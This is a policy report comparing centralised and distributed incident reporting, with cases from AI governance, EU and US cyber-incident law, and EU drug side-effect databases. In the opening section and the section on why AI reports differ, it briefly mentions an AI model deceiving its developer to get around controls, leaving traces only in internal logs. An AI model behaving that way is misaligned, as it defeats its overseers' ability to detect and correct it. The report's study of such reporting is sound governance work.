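# Centralised and distributed reporting channels for serious AI incidents

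## How incident reporting works and which parts can be centralised

Incident reporting means telling a responsible institution about an event that caused harm or could have caused it. Pilots report near-collisions, hospitals report transfusion errors, drug makers report suspected side effects, and companies report cyberattacks. Governments have begun to extend the practice to artificial intelligence, especially general-purpose AI, meaning models with many uses, such as those behind chatbots and software agents. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that real use produces failures that controlled tests before release did not anticipate, some from attacks and some from uses nobody had thought of.

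A centralised channel sends all reports of a given kind to one body, while a distributed channel divides them among several authorities by country, sector or subject. A report passes through several stages between the event and any resulting warning, and a government can centralise some of these stages and leave others distributed.

### What the reports are for

*Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020), the World Health Organization's guidance for hospitals and health ministries, lists five functions of reporting: public accountability, a response to the patients and families involved, a route for alerts, an indicator of risk, and a foundation for learning. Outside medicine, these reduce to four purposes: warning others who face the same danger, getting help to the people harmed, holding firms to account, and teaching engineers and regulators enough to prevent a repeat.

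Learning from incidents and holding people accountable for them are conflicting purposes. Hospital staff who expect punishment stop admitting mistakes, so the hazards behind those mistakes remain. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found the same conflict across nine safety-critical industries in the United States. Few reporting systems there serve both purposes, because the prospect of a fine deters people from volunteering what they know. A government that wants both learning and accountability may need two systems.

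Some evidence suggests that reporting can achieve each purpose. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms became more careful. On learning, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) stresses that reports can reveal new sources of risk without regulators having to specify the harms in advance, which is useful for a technology whose failures are hard to predict. In medicine, however, studies reviewed by WHO found that hospital reporting systems pick up only 7–15% of adverse events. After about two decades of experience, WHO's guidance treats reporting as one part of a safety programme and says it achieves little alone.

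### Incidents, near misses and signals

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, alongside events that did cause harm; other definitions exclude them. WHO makes finer distinctions, which it illustrates with a blood transfusion. If a nurse connects another patient's unit of blood but notices before the transfusion starts, that is a near miss. If the transfusion goes ahead but the blood happens to be compatible, it is a "no harm incident". If the patient dies of a reaction to the blood, it is a harmful incident. Under Wei and Heim's broader definition, the compatible transfusion would also be a near miss. Their AI example is a model that generates a political deepfake, which social media platforms remove before it spreads.

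They also separate events from the conditions that make them possible. A hazard is a capability or flaw that enables a system to do harm, and a "situation" is a hazard already exposed to the world, such as a dangerous capability in a publicly available model. The distinction affects who is likely to report. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can discover a hazard before anything has gone wrong, whereas an incident occurs only when the system interacts with its surroundings, so the witness may be a customer or a bystander.

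A signal, in the sense that drug-safety specialists give the word, is information suggesting a new or changed danger that deserves investigation. Suppose ten hospitals each record one near miss with mislabelled blood, and all ten describe the same label design. There are ten incidents and one signal, and no single hospital is well placed to notice it. (Sidhu and colleagues use "signal" differently, for the anomalies in a company's own monitoring that suggest an incident has occurred.)

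How much weight near misses deserve depends partly on how common they are. In a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues (2016), 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. An older estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody yet knows whether AI incidents follow the same proportions. Legal definitions differ on whether near misses count. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" covers harm that has happened. California's "critical safety incident" also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

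### Six steps from event to warning

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) divides incident reporting into collecting and filing reports, filtering out spurious ones, and analysing and responding to the rest. Comparing channels is easier with a finer division into trigger, filing, routing, storage, analysis and feedback. As a hypothetical example, a pharmacy chain runs a prescription assistant on another company's general-purpose model. The assistant misreads a unit and doubles a dose, and a patient falls ill.

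The trigger is the legal test that decides whether an incident must be reported. If the test is serious harm to health, it is unclear whether a night in hospital qualifies, and firms exploit such doubts. Kesari found that where state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies kept silent even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches. Jurisdictions can share a trigger even if they share no other part of the reporting system. New York's law on advanced AI models, as Sidhu and colleagues note, adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, though each state has its own reporting channel.

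Next, the pharmacy, the model's developer or both could file a report. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* would add AI agents as a source of reports. The form is the easiest part to centralise. WHO and the European Union tested a minimal common model for patient-safety reports against 407 reports in 25 formats from ten European countries. The model has eight categories of data, such as time, place and outcome, plus a space for free text. Seven of the ten countries already matched its categories fully, and none had to give up its national system. Under the OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, countries would similarly adopt a common approach to reporting AI incidents but remain free to decide how they respond.

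Routing determines which authorities receive the report. The overdose might concern a medicines regulator, an AI authority and, if patient data leaked, a privacy regulator. Either the pharmacy works out which authorities to notify and files with each one separately, or it files once through a portal that sends the report to the right ones.

Reports can be stored in one database, in several, or only in the files that pharmacies and developers already keep. Pooling reports brings in duplicates, meaning later reports of an event already in the database, but some of these add useful details. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) collects reports of aircraft striking wildlife from one main system and at least ten others. Dolbeer (2015) found that air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that had already arrived from elsewhere.

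At the analysis stage, people separate serious reports from trivial ones, reconstruct individual cases, and search for patterns across cases. One large hospital in the English Midlands generates 30,000 reports a year, and WHO observes that at such volumes there may be too little time and expertise for analysis. Searching for patterns also requires categories that have the same meaning in every report. A country can give this step alone to a specialist body. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates accidents but has no regulatory authority. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thinks a similar board for AI would be useful for investigating the root causes of significant incidents and sharing what it learned.

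Feedback returns the result to people who can act on it. For example, other pharmacies might get a warning, and the developer might correct the model. A central body can alert everyone at once, but WHO's guidance ranks alerts and new guidelines among the weaker ways to change what people do. It also says that an organisation has learned something only when the people involved work differently. Some of this last step therefore stays local even when the other steps are centralised.

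A government that promises "centralised reporting" may mean a single form, portal, database, team of analysts or regulator, and any of these can exist without the others.

### Four basic layouts

The simplest layout has one recipient. American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA removes the reporters' identities, and the FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Aviation reporting as a whole is still not centralised, because the FAA also has at least eight voluntary programmes of its own for different groups of employees.

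When reports go to several recipients, each authority takes those within its field. In the United States, for example, pesticide poisoning reporting involves farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories, most state governments, federal departments and international bodies. The systems span five levels, and information passes up from local to national. US cybersecurity reporting also has many recipients but is much less coordinated. Twenty-two federal agencies maintain at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another.

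A single entry point is one portal that takes a report once and forwards it to every authority entitled to it. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center does this for a wide range of emergencies. It forwards reports of ecological damage to the Environmental Protection Agency and reports of railway accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration, so the person reporting deals only with the Center. A single entry point simplifies filing and routing, but storage and analysis remain as divided as before unless the portal also keeps and studies the reports.

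In a distributed data network, records stay with their holders and a central body sends them queries. The US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel System works this way. Insurers and health systems keep patient records on their own computers in a common format. The agency's coordinating centre sends them a question, such as how many people taking a certain drug later had a stroke, and each holder runs the analysis and returns summary figures. The centre can study a very large population without holding everyone's files, but only if someone thinks to ask the question and the holders have recorded the relevant facts in comparable form.

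Real systems combine these layouts. The International Atomic Energy Agency collects reports from governments and generally requires a country to have a national reporting system before it can join the international one.

### Wei and Heim's design choices

In a paper completed at the research organisation RAND, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim offer the fullest framework so far for designing incident reporting systems for general-purpose AI. They reviewed reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare, and identified seven dimensions on which the designers of any system must make a choice.

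| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning; accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open; confidential; anonymous |
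| What follows a report | Sharing with trusted parties; public disclosure; audit; regulatory action |

They find seven pairings of reporter and recipient in practice. Members of the public report to a private database or a government agency. Users complain to the company that serves them. Industry employees, companies and outside experts, such as red-teamers or a victim's doctor, report to an agency. Governments report to other governments, usually at a higher level. Regulators generally handle mandatory reports from companies, because they can act on the reports. An agency without power to punish tends to win more trust, and it has less reason to avoid asking for reports that might embarrass it.

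Wei and Heim distinguish safety incidents, in which a system harms people, property or the environment, from rights violations and from security incidents, in which an outsider exploits a weakness in the system. One channel can receive reports of all three, but it must handle them differently, because publicising a safety hazard helps others avoid it, while publicising a security weakness may help an attacker.

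Reporters can be openly identified, confidential (only a few trusted people know the name) or fully anonymous. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. However, investigators cannot ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions, and protection does not guarantee participation. When the Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation model, again with NASA as the neutral recipient, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, because they compete fiercely and have disclosed little about their models. They also acknowledge that the framework is limited because its cases are American and they did not fully compare costs and benefits.

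### The case for each arrangement

The main argument for a centralised channel is that one body should see all the reports. In the invented case, the medicines regulator sees one overdose. If a factory abroad runs a different product on the same model and the same misreading of units ruins a chemical batch, another authority sees an industrial accident, and neither has reason to suspect the model. A body that received both reports could match them. Sidhu and colleagues argue more generally that the signs of an AI incident are spread across developers, cloud providers and the firms that build on a model, so no single actor can see them all. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that every reporting duty it examined covers only what one actor controls, such as a provider's own model or a platform's own service, and that none requires anybody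 to combine reports across providers or compare models. The EU comes closest to a complete chain of reporting, but even there authorities see each provider separately.

One argument for distributed channels is that specialised bodies already have knowledge needed to act on a report. A medicines regulator knows what a doubled dose does and which pharmacies to call, while a general AI office would have to find out. Wei and Heim conclude from other industries that local and specialised systems handle narrow incidents better and can set lower thresholds, so they record minor events that a national body would ignore. Separate channels for separate groups also bring in reports that a single channel might miss. In an emergency department that Reznek and colleagues (2015) studied, staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers also identified some.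 People also tend to report to those they already deal with. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and 10% told a public authority.

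## Cyber incident reports in the EU and the US

The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive of 2022, distributes reports of serious cyberattacks among national bodies, which send summaries to an EU agency. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), also of 2022, would centralise reports by requiring organisations in sectors such as energy and health to send them to one federal agency. The European requirement already applies in much of the EU, but the American one does not yet bind any company because the agency has not published the final rule needed to bring it into force.

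### One attack under two laws

Suppose a company runs hospitals in Belgium and Ohio, and its Belgian laboratory also tests samples for clinics in the Netherlands. At 6 a.m. on a Monday, staff in Belgium and Ohio find that criminals have encrypted the patient records in a ransomware attack and left a note demanding money for the key. The American subsidiary pays at noon on Wednesday. The table gives the deadline for each report, assuming that managers recognise at once how serious the attack is and that the American rule is in force.

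| Latest time | Belgian hospitals, under NIS2 | Ohio hospitals, under CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 6 a.m. | Early warning (24 hours) | None |
| Thursday, 6 a.m. | Incident notification (72 hours) | Incident report (72 hours) |
| Thursday, noon | None | Ransom payment report (24 hours after payment) |
| One month after the notification | Final report | No fixed date; further reports when substantial new facts emerge |

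Under NIS2, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of a significant incident, while under CIRCIA it starts when the company reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred. This slight difference hardly matters with ransomware, since the attackers announce themselves. But after a quiet theft of data, a company might investigate for weeks before it believed anything reportable had happened.

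### How NIS2 divides the work

NIS2 covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, finance and health. Because it is a directive, each member state writes its own law to implement it, and some have taken longer than others. The Dutch law took effect only on 15 August 2026, according to Legiscope's *NIS2 enforcement tracker 2026*.

Article 23 requires organisations to report significant incidents. An incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe disruption to an organisation's services, financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people (EUR-Lex, 2022). Organisations must therefore report some incidents that did no harm. If attackers had entered the hospital network but staff had removed them before they encrypted anything, the company would probably still have to report. If a filter had blocked the attackers' email, that would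 be a near miss, which Article 30 lets any organisation report voluntarily, though authorities may deal with mandatory reports first.

The early warning only has to say whether the company suspects a crime, where applicable, and whether the incident might affect other countries. The 72-hour notification adds a first assessment of severity and impact. It also includes any available "indicators of compromise", which are technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. The final report describes the incident in detail, including its likely root cause and the measures the company has taken. If the attack is still going on after a month, the company files a progress report, then the final report within a month of dealing with the incident. Reporting in stages lets the hospital report quickly and provide accurate details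 later.

Each member state decides whether reports go to its computer security incident response team (CSIRT), the technical specialists who help organisations handle attacks, or to a "competent authority", a regulator that can inspect and punish. A regulator that receives a report must forward it to the CSIRT immediately.

The recipient of the early warning must also reply, within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if the hospital asks, advice on limiting the damage. The CSIRT must provide technical support on request. This help gives the hospital a reason to report on Monday morning besides avoiding fines.

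Under NIS2, failing to notify a significant incident counts as a serious infringement. For the most important organisations, national law must allow fines of up to at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. "The mere act of notification" does not increase liability, but this protects only the act of reporting. A regulator may order an audit because a significant incident has occurred, and the audit may find that the organisation neglected its security. Wei and Heim observe that agencies without power to punish tend to win more trust. This suggests that a country's choice of a CSIRT or a regulator to receive reports could affect how candid they are, although NIS2 lets the two work closely enough that companies may not see much difference.

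### Sharing across borders

The attack on the Belgian laboratory also affects the Dutch clinics. They could learn of it through official channels or from the company, which must notify its customers "where appropriate" if the incident is likely to disrupt its services. Where appropriate, and particularly when an incident concerns two or more member states, the Belgian authorities must inform the other affected countries and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Notifications can pass through each country's liaison office, called a "single point of contact". If the public needs to know, the authorities may publish a warning after consulting the company, or require the company to publish one.

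The exchange depends heavily on the Belgian recipient recognising that the Dutch have a problem. The early warning's question about cross-border effects helps, but a hospital in its first day without records may not know the answer. In practice the exchange appears to work poorly. In September 2026 the EU Court of Auditors criticised the bloc's response to major cyber incidents, and *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident Response* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that gaps in information sharing were part of the problem.

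NIS2 reduces the number of countries some firms have to deal with. Cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces and similar businesses answer to the authorities in the country where they mainly take their cybersecurity decisions, even if they serve customers all over the EU. But a hospital company with subsidiaries in several member states answers to the authorities in each state.

Every three months, each country's single point of contact also sends ENISA a summary of anonymised and aggregated data on incidents, threats and near misses. ENISA reports its findings to governments and the network of CSIRTs every six months. This centralises the counting more than the analysis. If the same flaw in hospital software led to one attack in each of five countries, the totals might show five attacks on hospitals but not the flaw they shared.

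The EU is standardising its incident reports. On 26 May 2026, the NIS2 Cooperation Group, made up of national governments, the European Commission and ENISA, agreed on common reporting templates, according to the Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026). The Commission plans to make the templates mandatory, and has separately proposed a single entry point for several kinds of report. The templates would make national figures easier to add up, but they would not by themselves make countries agree on which incidents to report.

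### CIRCIA and its single recipient

Two attacks led to CIRCIA. In the SolarWinds attack, spies used a software supplier's updates to enter its customers' networks, including those of government departments. The Colonial Pipeline attack shut down a major fuel pipeline. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) explains that officials concluded voluntary reporting had left the government unaware of major incidents. Many reporting requirements already existed, including data breach laws in all 50 states, but no agency was responsible for combining the reports into an overall view.

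The law gives that job to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), a proposed rule published that April, sets out the details. The Ohio hospitals would fill in a form on CISA's website, or have someone else do so, and could cover the incident and the ransom payment in one report. They would then send supplements whenever they learned something substantially new.

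An organisation in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors would have to report if it is too large to qualify as a small business or if it meets criteria specific to its sector. CISA estimates that 316,244 organisations would qualify. The largest group under the sector criteria is 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*). An incident would be reportable if it had any of four effects: a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability; a serious effect on safety and resilience; a significant disruption of operations; or a significant compromise through a third party. The affected system does not have to be critical, so a severe enough attack on a hospital's payroll system would count.

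CISA forecast 210,525 reports between 2023 and 2033, or about two for every three covered organisations. It estimated that the rule would cost $2.6 billion, or about $12,350 per report, with industry paying $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion. Industry's largest expense would be working out what the rule requires, followed by preserving records and then by the reporting itself. Much of the cost of such a broad rule would therefore fall on organisations that never have an incident to report.

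The Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA*, a 2024 briefing for Congress, cites an estimate that cybercrime would cost the United States over $450 billion that year. CISA's annualised cost figure for the rule, $244.6 million, is about 0.05% of that, so the rule would pay for itself if it prevented that share of the losses. It is harder to say whether it would. CISA expects to detect attack campaigns earlier, warn organisations about weaknesses criminals are exploiting, and help software makers fix their products, but its summary does not quantify these benefits. The Congressional Research Service identified CISA's ability to turn the reports into useful intelligence as a matter for Congress to watch.

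CIRCIA exempts companies' reports from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act and bars regulators from using them as evidence in enforcement actions. If a company does not report, CISA can request the information, then issue a subpoena, and finally ask the Attorney General to go to court. Frank Balonis, a security executive whom Poireault interviewed, notes that the protections do not cover the underlying incident or answers compelled by a subpoena. A company that expects CISA to find out anyway is therefore better off reporting first.

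### The exception for similar reports

CIRCIA leaves companies' older reporting duties in place, so adding a central recipient increases their paperwork. The law tries to limit this duplication by exempting a company from reporting to CISA if another federal rule, law or contract already requires it to send substantially similar information to another agency within a substantially similar time, and if that agency has an agreement to share the report with CISA. For those companies, filing would remain distributed, and the reports would be centralised afterwards when the agencies share them with CISA.

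The exception applies only if two agencies have signed an agreement, so the company cannot invoke it on its own judgement. The proposed rule did not name any existing requirement that would qualify. Defence contractors already report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense, and they will have to report the same incidents to CISA unless the two agencies reach an agreement. The Ohio hospitals might also have to report twice, to CISA and under federal health privacy law. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September 2026 that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The final text, which is not yet public, will show how many agreements resulted.

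### Delays and the 2026 town halls

Congress gave CISA until October 2025 to finish the rule. CISA missed that deadline, and then its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), and no news of its publication had appeared by early December. Such reviews can take up to 90 days, so this one could last until the end of December.

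The text under review is not public. In *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, published in October 2026, the law firm Wiley says it is unclear how far CISA changed its proposal in response to criticism. The best clues come from town halls that CISA held in June 2026. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), three lawyers at Covington & Burling, report that many speakers wanted the rule to cover fewer organisations. Many asked CISA to drop the size test, which brings in any sizeable business in a critical sector, however minor its role there.

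Other speakers objected that the definition of an incident would flood CISA with reports of little value. CISA made no commitment on either point, but repeatedly asked for specific wording and objective criteria. When speakers complained about the 72-hour limit, officials replied that companies could report what they knew and add the rest later. Fein and colleagues took this to mean that CISA cares most about speed and might accept shorter reports to get it. They did not expect the main requirements to change much.

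The speakers mostly represented organisations that would have to comply, so their warnings about volume are also arguments for less work for themselves. Their concern is still reasonable, because CISA itself forecast an average of about 19,000 reports a year and has been short of staff. In September 2026 it had still not filled hundreds of critical vacancies, though it was close to doing so (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). A narrower rule would be easier for CISA to handle but would leave more of the gaps that Congress wanted to close.

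### What the reports have produced

ENISA publishes anonymised totals from European incident reports through an online system called CIRAS, but they are hard to interpret. Otmar Lendl of Austria's national CSIRT examined them in CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026) and wrote, "I don't think they are fit for decision making."

Part of the problem may be that countries count different things. A medium-sized member state told Lendl that it receives even fewer reports than Austria. If a small country sets a low threshold, or persuades its companies to report minor problems, its reports can far outnumber those of much larger countries in the EU total. The published figures are not broken down by country, so outsiders cannot tell whether this is happening. The figures also seem to combine reports made under several laws. Every incident in the first eight years is categorised as "other", and Lendl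 suspects that these came from telecoms regulation.

For years, system failures far outnumbered malicious acts in the EU data, but in 2025 malicious acts overtook them. Attacks may have increased, but NIS2 was also bringing new organisations under reporting requirements, and countries may have begun to include more voluntary reports, which in Austria describe attacks more often than mandatory ones do. The published data is not detailed enough to tell these explanations apart. Lendl compares the change to hospital statistics in which violence suddenly accounts for half of all emergency treatment, which nobody would publish without checking whether the change came from one city or from a new way of keeping records.

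ENISA could improve its analysis while letting countries keep their secrecy. Lendl suggests counting reports by the number of months since NIS2 took effect in each country, rather than by calendar year, which would reveal the jump caused by the new law. ENISA could also show, without naming countries, how the 27 member states differ in reports per head or in the share of incidents they class as significant.

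ENISA also publishes a much larger figure in its annual threat report, but it is not a count of NIS2 notifications. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026 Separates Volume From Impact* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition analysed 8,257 incidents, of which 51.3% were denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website with traffic. In its acknowledgements, ENISA (2026) thanks Europol and information-sharing groups from the car, aviation and internet domain industries, among others. The figures illustrate the danger of ranking threats by the number of reports. Organisations in the most critical sectors describe denial-of-service attacks as "noise". Financially motivated attacks, such as ransomware, make up only 29.2% of the incidents, yet ENISA considers them the most damaging to EU organisations in the short term.

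No published evidence shows that mandatory reports under NIS2 led to particular warnings, or that those warnings prevented further attacks. The closest available figures count warnings but don't identify their sources. In 2025 Belgium's national cybersecurity centre (CCB) issued 264 technical advisories and shared 568 threat intelligence reports through its early warning portal, according to its *Key figures 2025*. Some may have begun with a company's notification, and others may have come from security firms, foreign governments or the centre's own monitoring. ENISA's assessments are more general. According to *European cyber security watchdog* (Kitson, 2026), the one covering 2025 and 2026 called the threat level "substantial", which would not help a hospital decide what to check on its network. CSIRTs may well be passing on useful warnings in confidence, but no one can measure this from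 the public record.

The United States offers even less to assess, since only federal civilian agencies must now report to CISA, while other organisations can do so voluntarily. On 9 November 2026, CISA introduced a more detailed form that describes attackers' behaviour using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking methods. Consistent terms should help analysts recognise that apparently separate incidents belong to one campaign. Mascellino quotes CISA official Chris Butera as saying that the agency can use such reports to identify campaigns and warn potential targets. This is plausible, but Butera gave no figure for how often it happens, and there is no evidence yet on whether the mandatory system would do better.

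### Why AI reports are different

Protections of the kind CIRCIA offers would reassure an AI developer less than a hospital reporting ransomware, because they cover the report but leave the underlying event open to investigation. The hospital is usually reporting an event that was mainly the work of criminals. A developer that reports dangerous behaviour by a model is reporting on its own product, and a court may examine that behaviour to decide whether the developer was negligent.

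The contrast is only partial. A hospital with weak security also has something to hide, and an AI developer can be a victim too, for instance when hackers steal a model. According to Lendl's account of the EU data, most reported incidents until 2025 were system failures. European authorities therefore have years of experience with companies reporting their own failures, which no attacker caused. Those reports are a closer precedent for AI than ransomware reports are, although a telecoms company can hardly hide a network failure from its customers.

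How visible an incident is to outsiders may matter more than who is to blame for it. When ransomware closes a hospital, patients notice, and the criminals may publish stolen records to increase the pressure. An authority that has received no report can then ask why. But if a model deceives its developer during internal use, the only traces may be in the developer's logs. CISA's subpoena power would be of little use if nobody outside the company suspected an incident.

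Warnings about AI incidents would also need to reach different people from warnings about cyber incidents. Criminals reuse their tools, so an internet address from one hospital's report can help thousands of unrelated organisations protect themselves. A flaw in an AI model affects the businesses that built products on that model, and perhaps other developers who trained their models similarly. The model's developer can often correct it, but may not want competitors to learn what went wrong.

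CIRCIA would cover 316,244 organisations, but only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models. One agency could closely read every report from so few companies. However, anonymised summaries like ENISA's would give them little protection, because readers could often guess which one had filed a report.

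## Drug side-effect reports

Medicines regulators receive far too many reports to read each one closely. In 2025 the EU's database received about 1.77 million reports of suspected side effects. Regulators have been adjusting their reporting channels for sixty years. In November 2017 the EU moved drug companies from a distributed channel to a central one on a single day, which was close to an experiment.

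### From thalidomide to VigiBase

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It harmed roughly 10,000 babies, many born with missing or shortened limbs, before its maker withdrew it in Germany in November 1961. Most doctors had seen no more than one or two such births, and nobody was responsible for counting them all. Governments responded with schemes for doctors to report suspected side effects, and the first European directive on medicines followed in 1965, as *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries* recounts.

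Reporting side effects after a drug goes on sale is necessary because trials are too small to find them all. A trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a reaction that affects one person in 10,000. The European Commission's *Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2008) put deaths from drug reactions at 197,000 a year across the EU, though many of those reactions were already well known.

Suppose a woman in Lisbon develops a severe rash after starting a new epilepsy drug. She or her doctor can tell either the Portuguese medicines authority or the company that sells the drug. EU law requires whichever one is told to send a report to EudraVigilance, the EU database run by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), within 15 days if the reaction is serious and 90 days if it is not. EudraVigilance forwards a copy to the Portuguese authority if the company filed the report, and the company can find the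 report in the database if the authority filed it. EU law does not require the woman or her doctor to report the reaction, although some countries' own laws require doctors to do so.

EMA then passes the report to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database. WHO began pooling national reports from ten countries in 1968. VigiBase now holds more than 40 million reports, and over 150 countries contribute. EudraVigilance supplied 658,743 reports in 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

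At the end of 2025, EudraVigilance held 31.3 million reports describing 17.9 million cases. There are more reports than cases because each follow-up on a patient counts as a new report. Nearly two thirds of the reports it received that year concerned patients outside Europe, because companies that sell a drug in the EU must also report serious reactions to it in other countries.

### What changed in November 2017

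Before the EU simplified its reporting rules, a company selling one drug in twenty EU countries dealt with twenty authorities, only some of which wanted reports of minor reactions. Brosch set out the old and new rules in an EMA training course, *Preparing for the simplified reporting of suspected adverse reactions in the EU*.

| Report | Before 22 November 2017 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Company: serious reaction in the EU | To the authority of the country where it happened, within 15 days | To EudraVigilance, within 15 days |
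| Company: serious reaction elsewhere | To EudraVigilance within 15 days, and to national authorities that asked for it | To EudraVigilance, within 15 days |
| Company: non-serious reaction in the EU | To the national authority, if that country required it | To EudraVigilance, within 90 days |
| National authority: report it has received | Serious cases to EudraVigilance within 15 days; a copy of those reported to it directly also went to the company | To EudraVigilance, within 15 or 90 days; the company looks there |
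| Reports for WHO | Each country sent its own | EMA sends them all |

The new route halved the longest permitted delay for reports of serious reactions in the EU. A company used to have 15 days to tell the national authority, which then had another 15 days to make the report available centrally. The report now has to reach the central database within 15 days.

Some national regulators wanted companies to file twice, once with EudraVigilance and once with the country where the reaction occurred. The European Commission (2008) refused, reasoning that a second filing was redundant if every authority could see the central database. National authorities still receive company reports under central filing, because EudraVigilance forwards to each authority the ones it has asked for. It forwarded 390,527 reports in about the first year, according to EMA's *What's new in Pharmacovigilance?* (2018).

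The EU changed over slowly. The law dates from 2010, but companies had to wait until an independent audit had found the database fully functional. According to EMA's *EudraVigilance Operational Plan* (2018), the database passed in early 2017. EMA's board confirmed the result that May, and the changeover was due six months later. Companies and authorities could keep using the older electronic format while they upgraded their systems, and about four fifths of submissions in the first year still used it.

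### What the switch did to volume and workload

The number of reports rose by 37% in 2018, to just over two million. EMA's *2018 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2019) gives as the main reason that non-serious reactions became reportable throughout the EU, a change that took effect on the same day as the simpler channel. The figures are consistent with this, since the increase was around 540,000 reports and the database received 647,192 non-serious reports in roughly its first year under the new rules. Numbers were also rising beforehand. Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, noted a 19% rise in 2017, when the new rules applied for less than six weeks. The volumes are therefore almost no evidence of whether a single destination encourages people to report.

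In its 2008 assessment, the Commission estimated that handling individual reports cost the industry €299 million a year and that a single filing point would save €77.1 million of that. But it extrapolated from five companies, whose expected savings ranged from 8.4% to 53.3%. The estimate covered duplicate filing but left out the cost of the reading that companies would have to do once the database was open to them.

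In Pink Sheet's *Pharma Frustrated With Revamped EudraVigilance Database*, drug companies complained of wasting time on that reading, which included hundreds of extra reports. Part of the reason is a rule that EMA clarified in 2018, quoted in *EMA clarification on the download of SARs from EudraVigilance*. A company must copy into its own database every case that a national authority submits about a substance it sells, unless it can rule out that the patient took its product. It can choose whether to copy cases filed by other companies, but it must document the decision. If a patient reports a reaction to ibuprofen without naming the brand, every company that sells ibuprofen in Europe may have to record the same case.

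Companies downloaded 14.2 million reports in 2018, or about seven for every report the database received that year. Some edited the reports to tidy them up and sent them back. As Pink Sheet's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance* describes, these edited versions added no new information from a patient or doctor, created duplicates and overwhelmed the system, and companies were soon told to stop. By 2025 downloads had fallen to 6.4 million, still more than three for every new report. The switch removed much of the duplicate filing, but it also encouraged companies to read many of the same reports. EMA's annual reports give the number of reports but not the hours spent on them, so they cannot show whether the switch reduced the industry's work overall.

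The central arrangement has a clearer benefit in screening medical journals. Companies must look for side effects described in these journals, and when several of them sell the same drug, each may find the same article and report the same patient. Since 2015 EMA has done this reading for a list of substances and journals, so the companies don't have to. In ten years the service created over 58,000 cases, work that many companies would otherwise have duplicated.

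### Quality, speed and the cost of depending on one system

There is little evidence on report quality. *Quality of Reports on Drug Toxicity in Eudravigilance* scored ten years of reports on five drugs, including paracetamol and fentanyl, and rated them low to medium overall. Reports from regulators were the best, and those from consumers were very poor. This hints that quality falls when a national authority no longer handles a company's report before it enters the central database. But the paper compares types of sender, not reports from before and after 2017, and regulators may receive better-documented cases.

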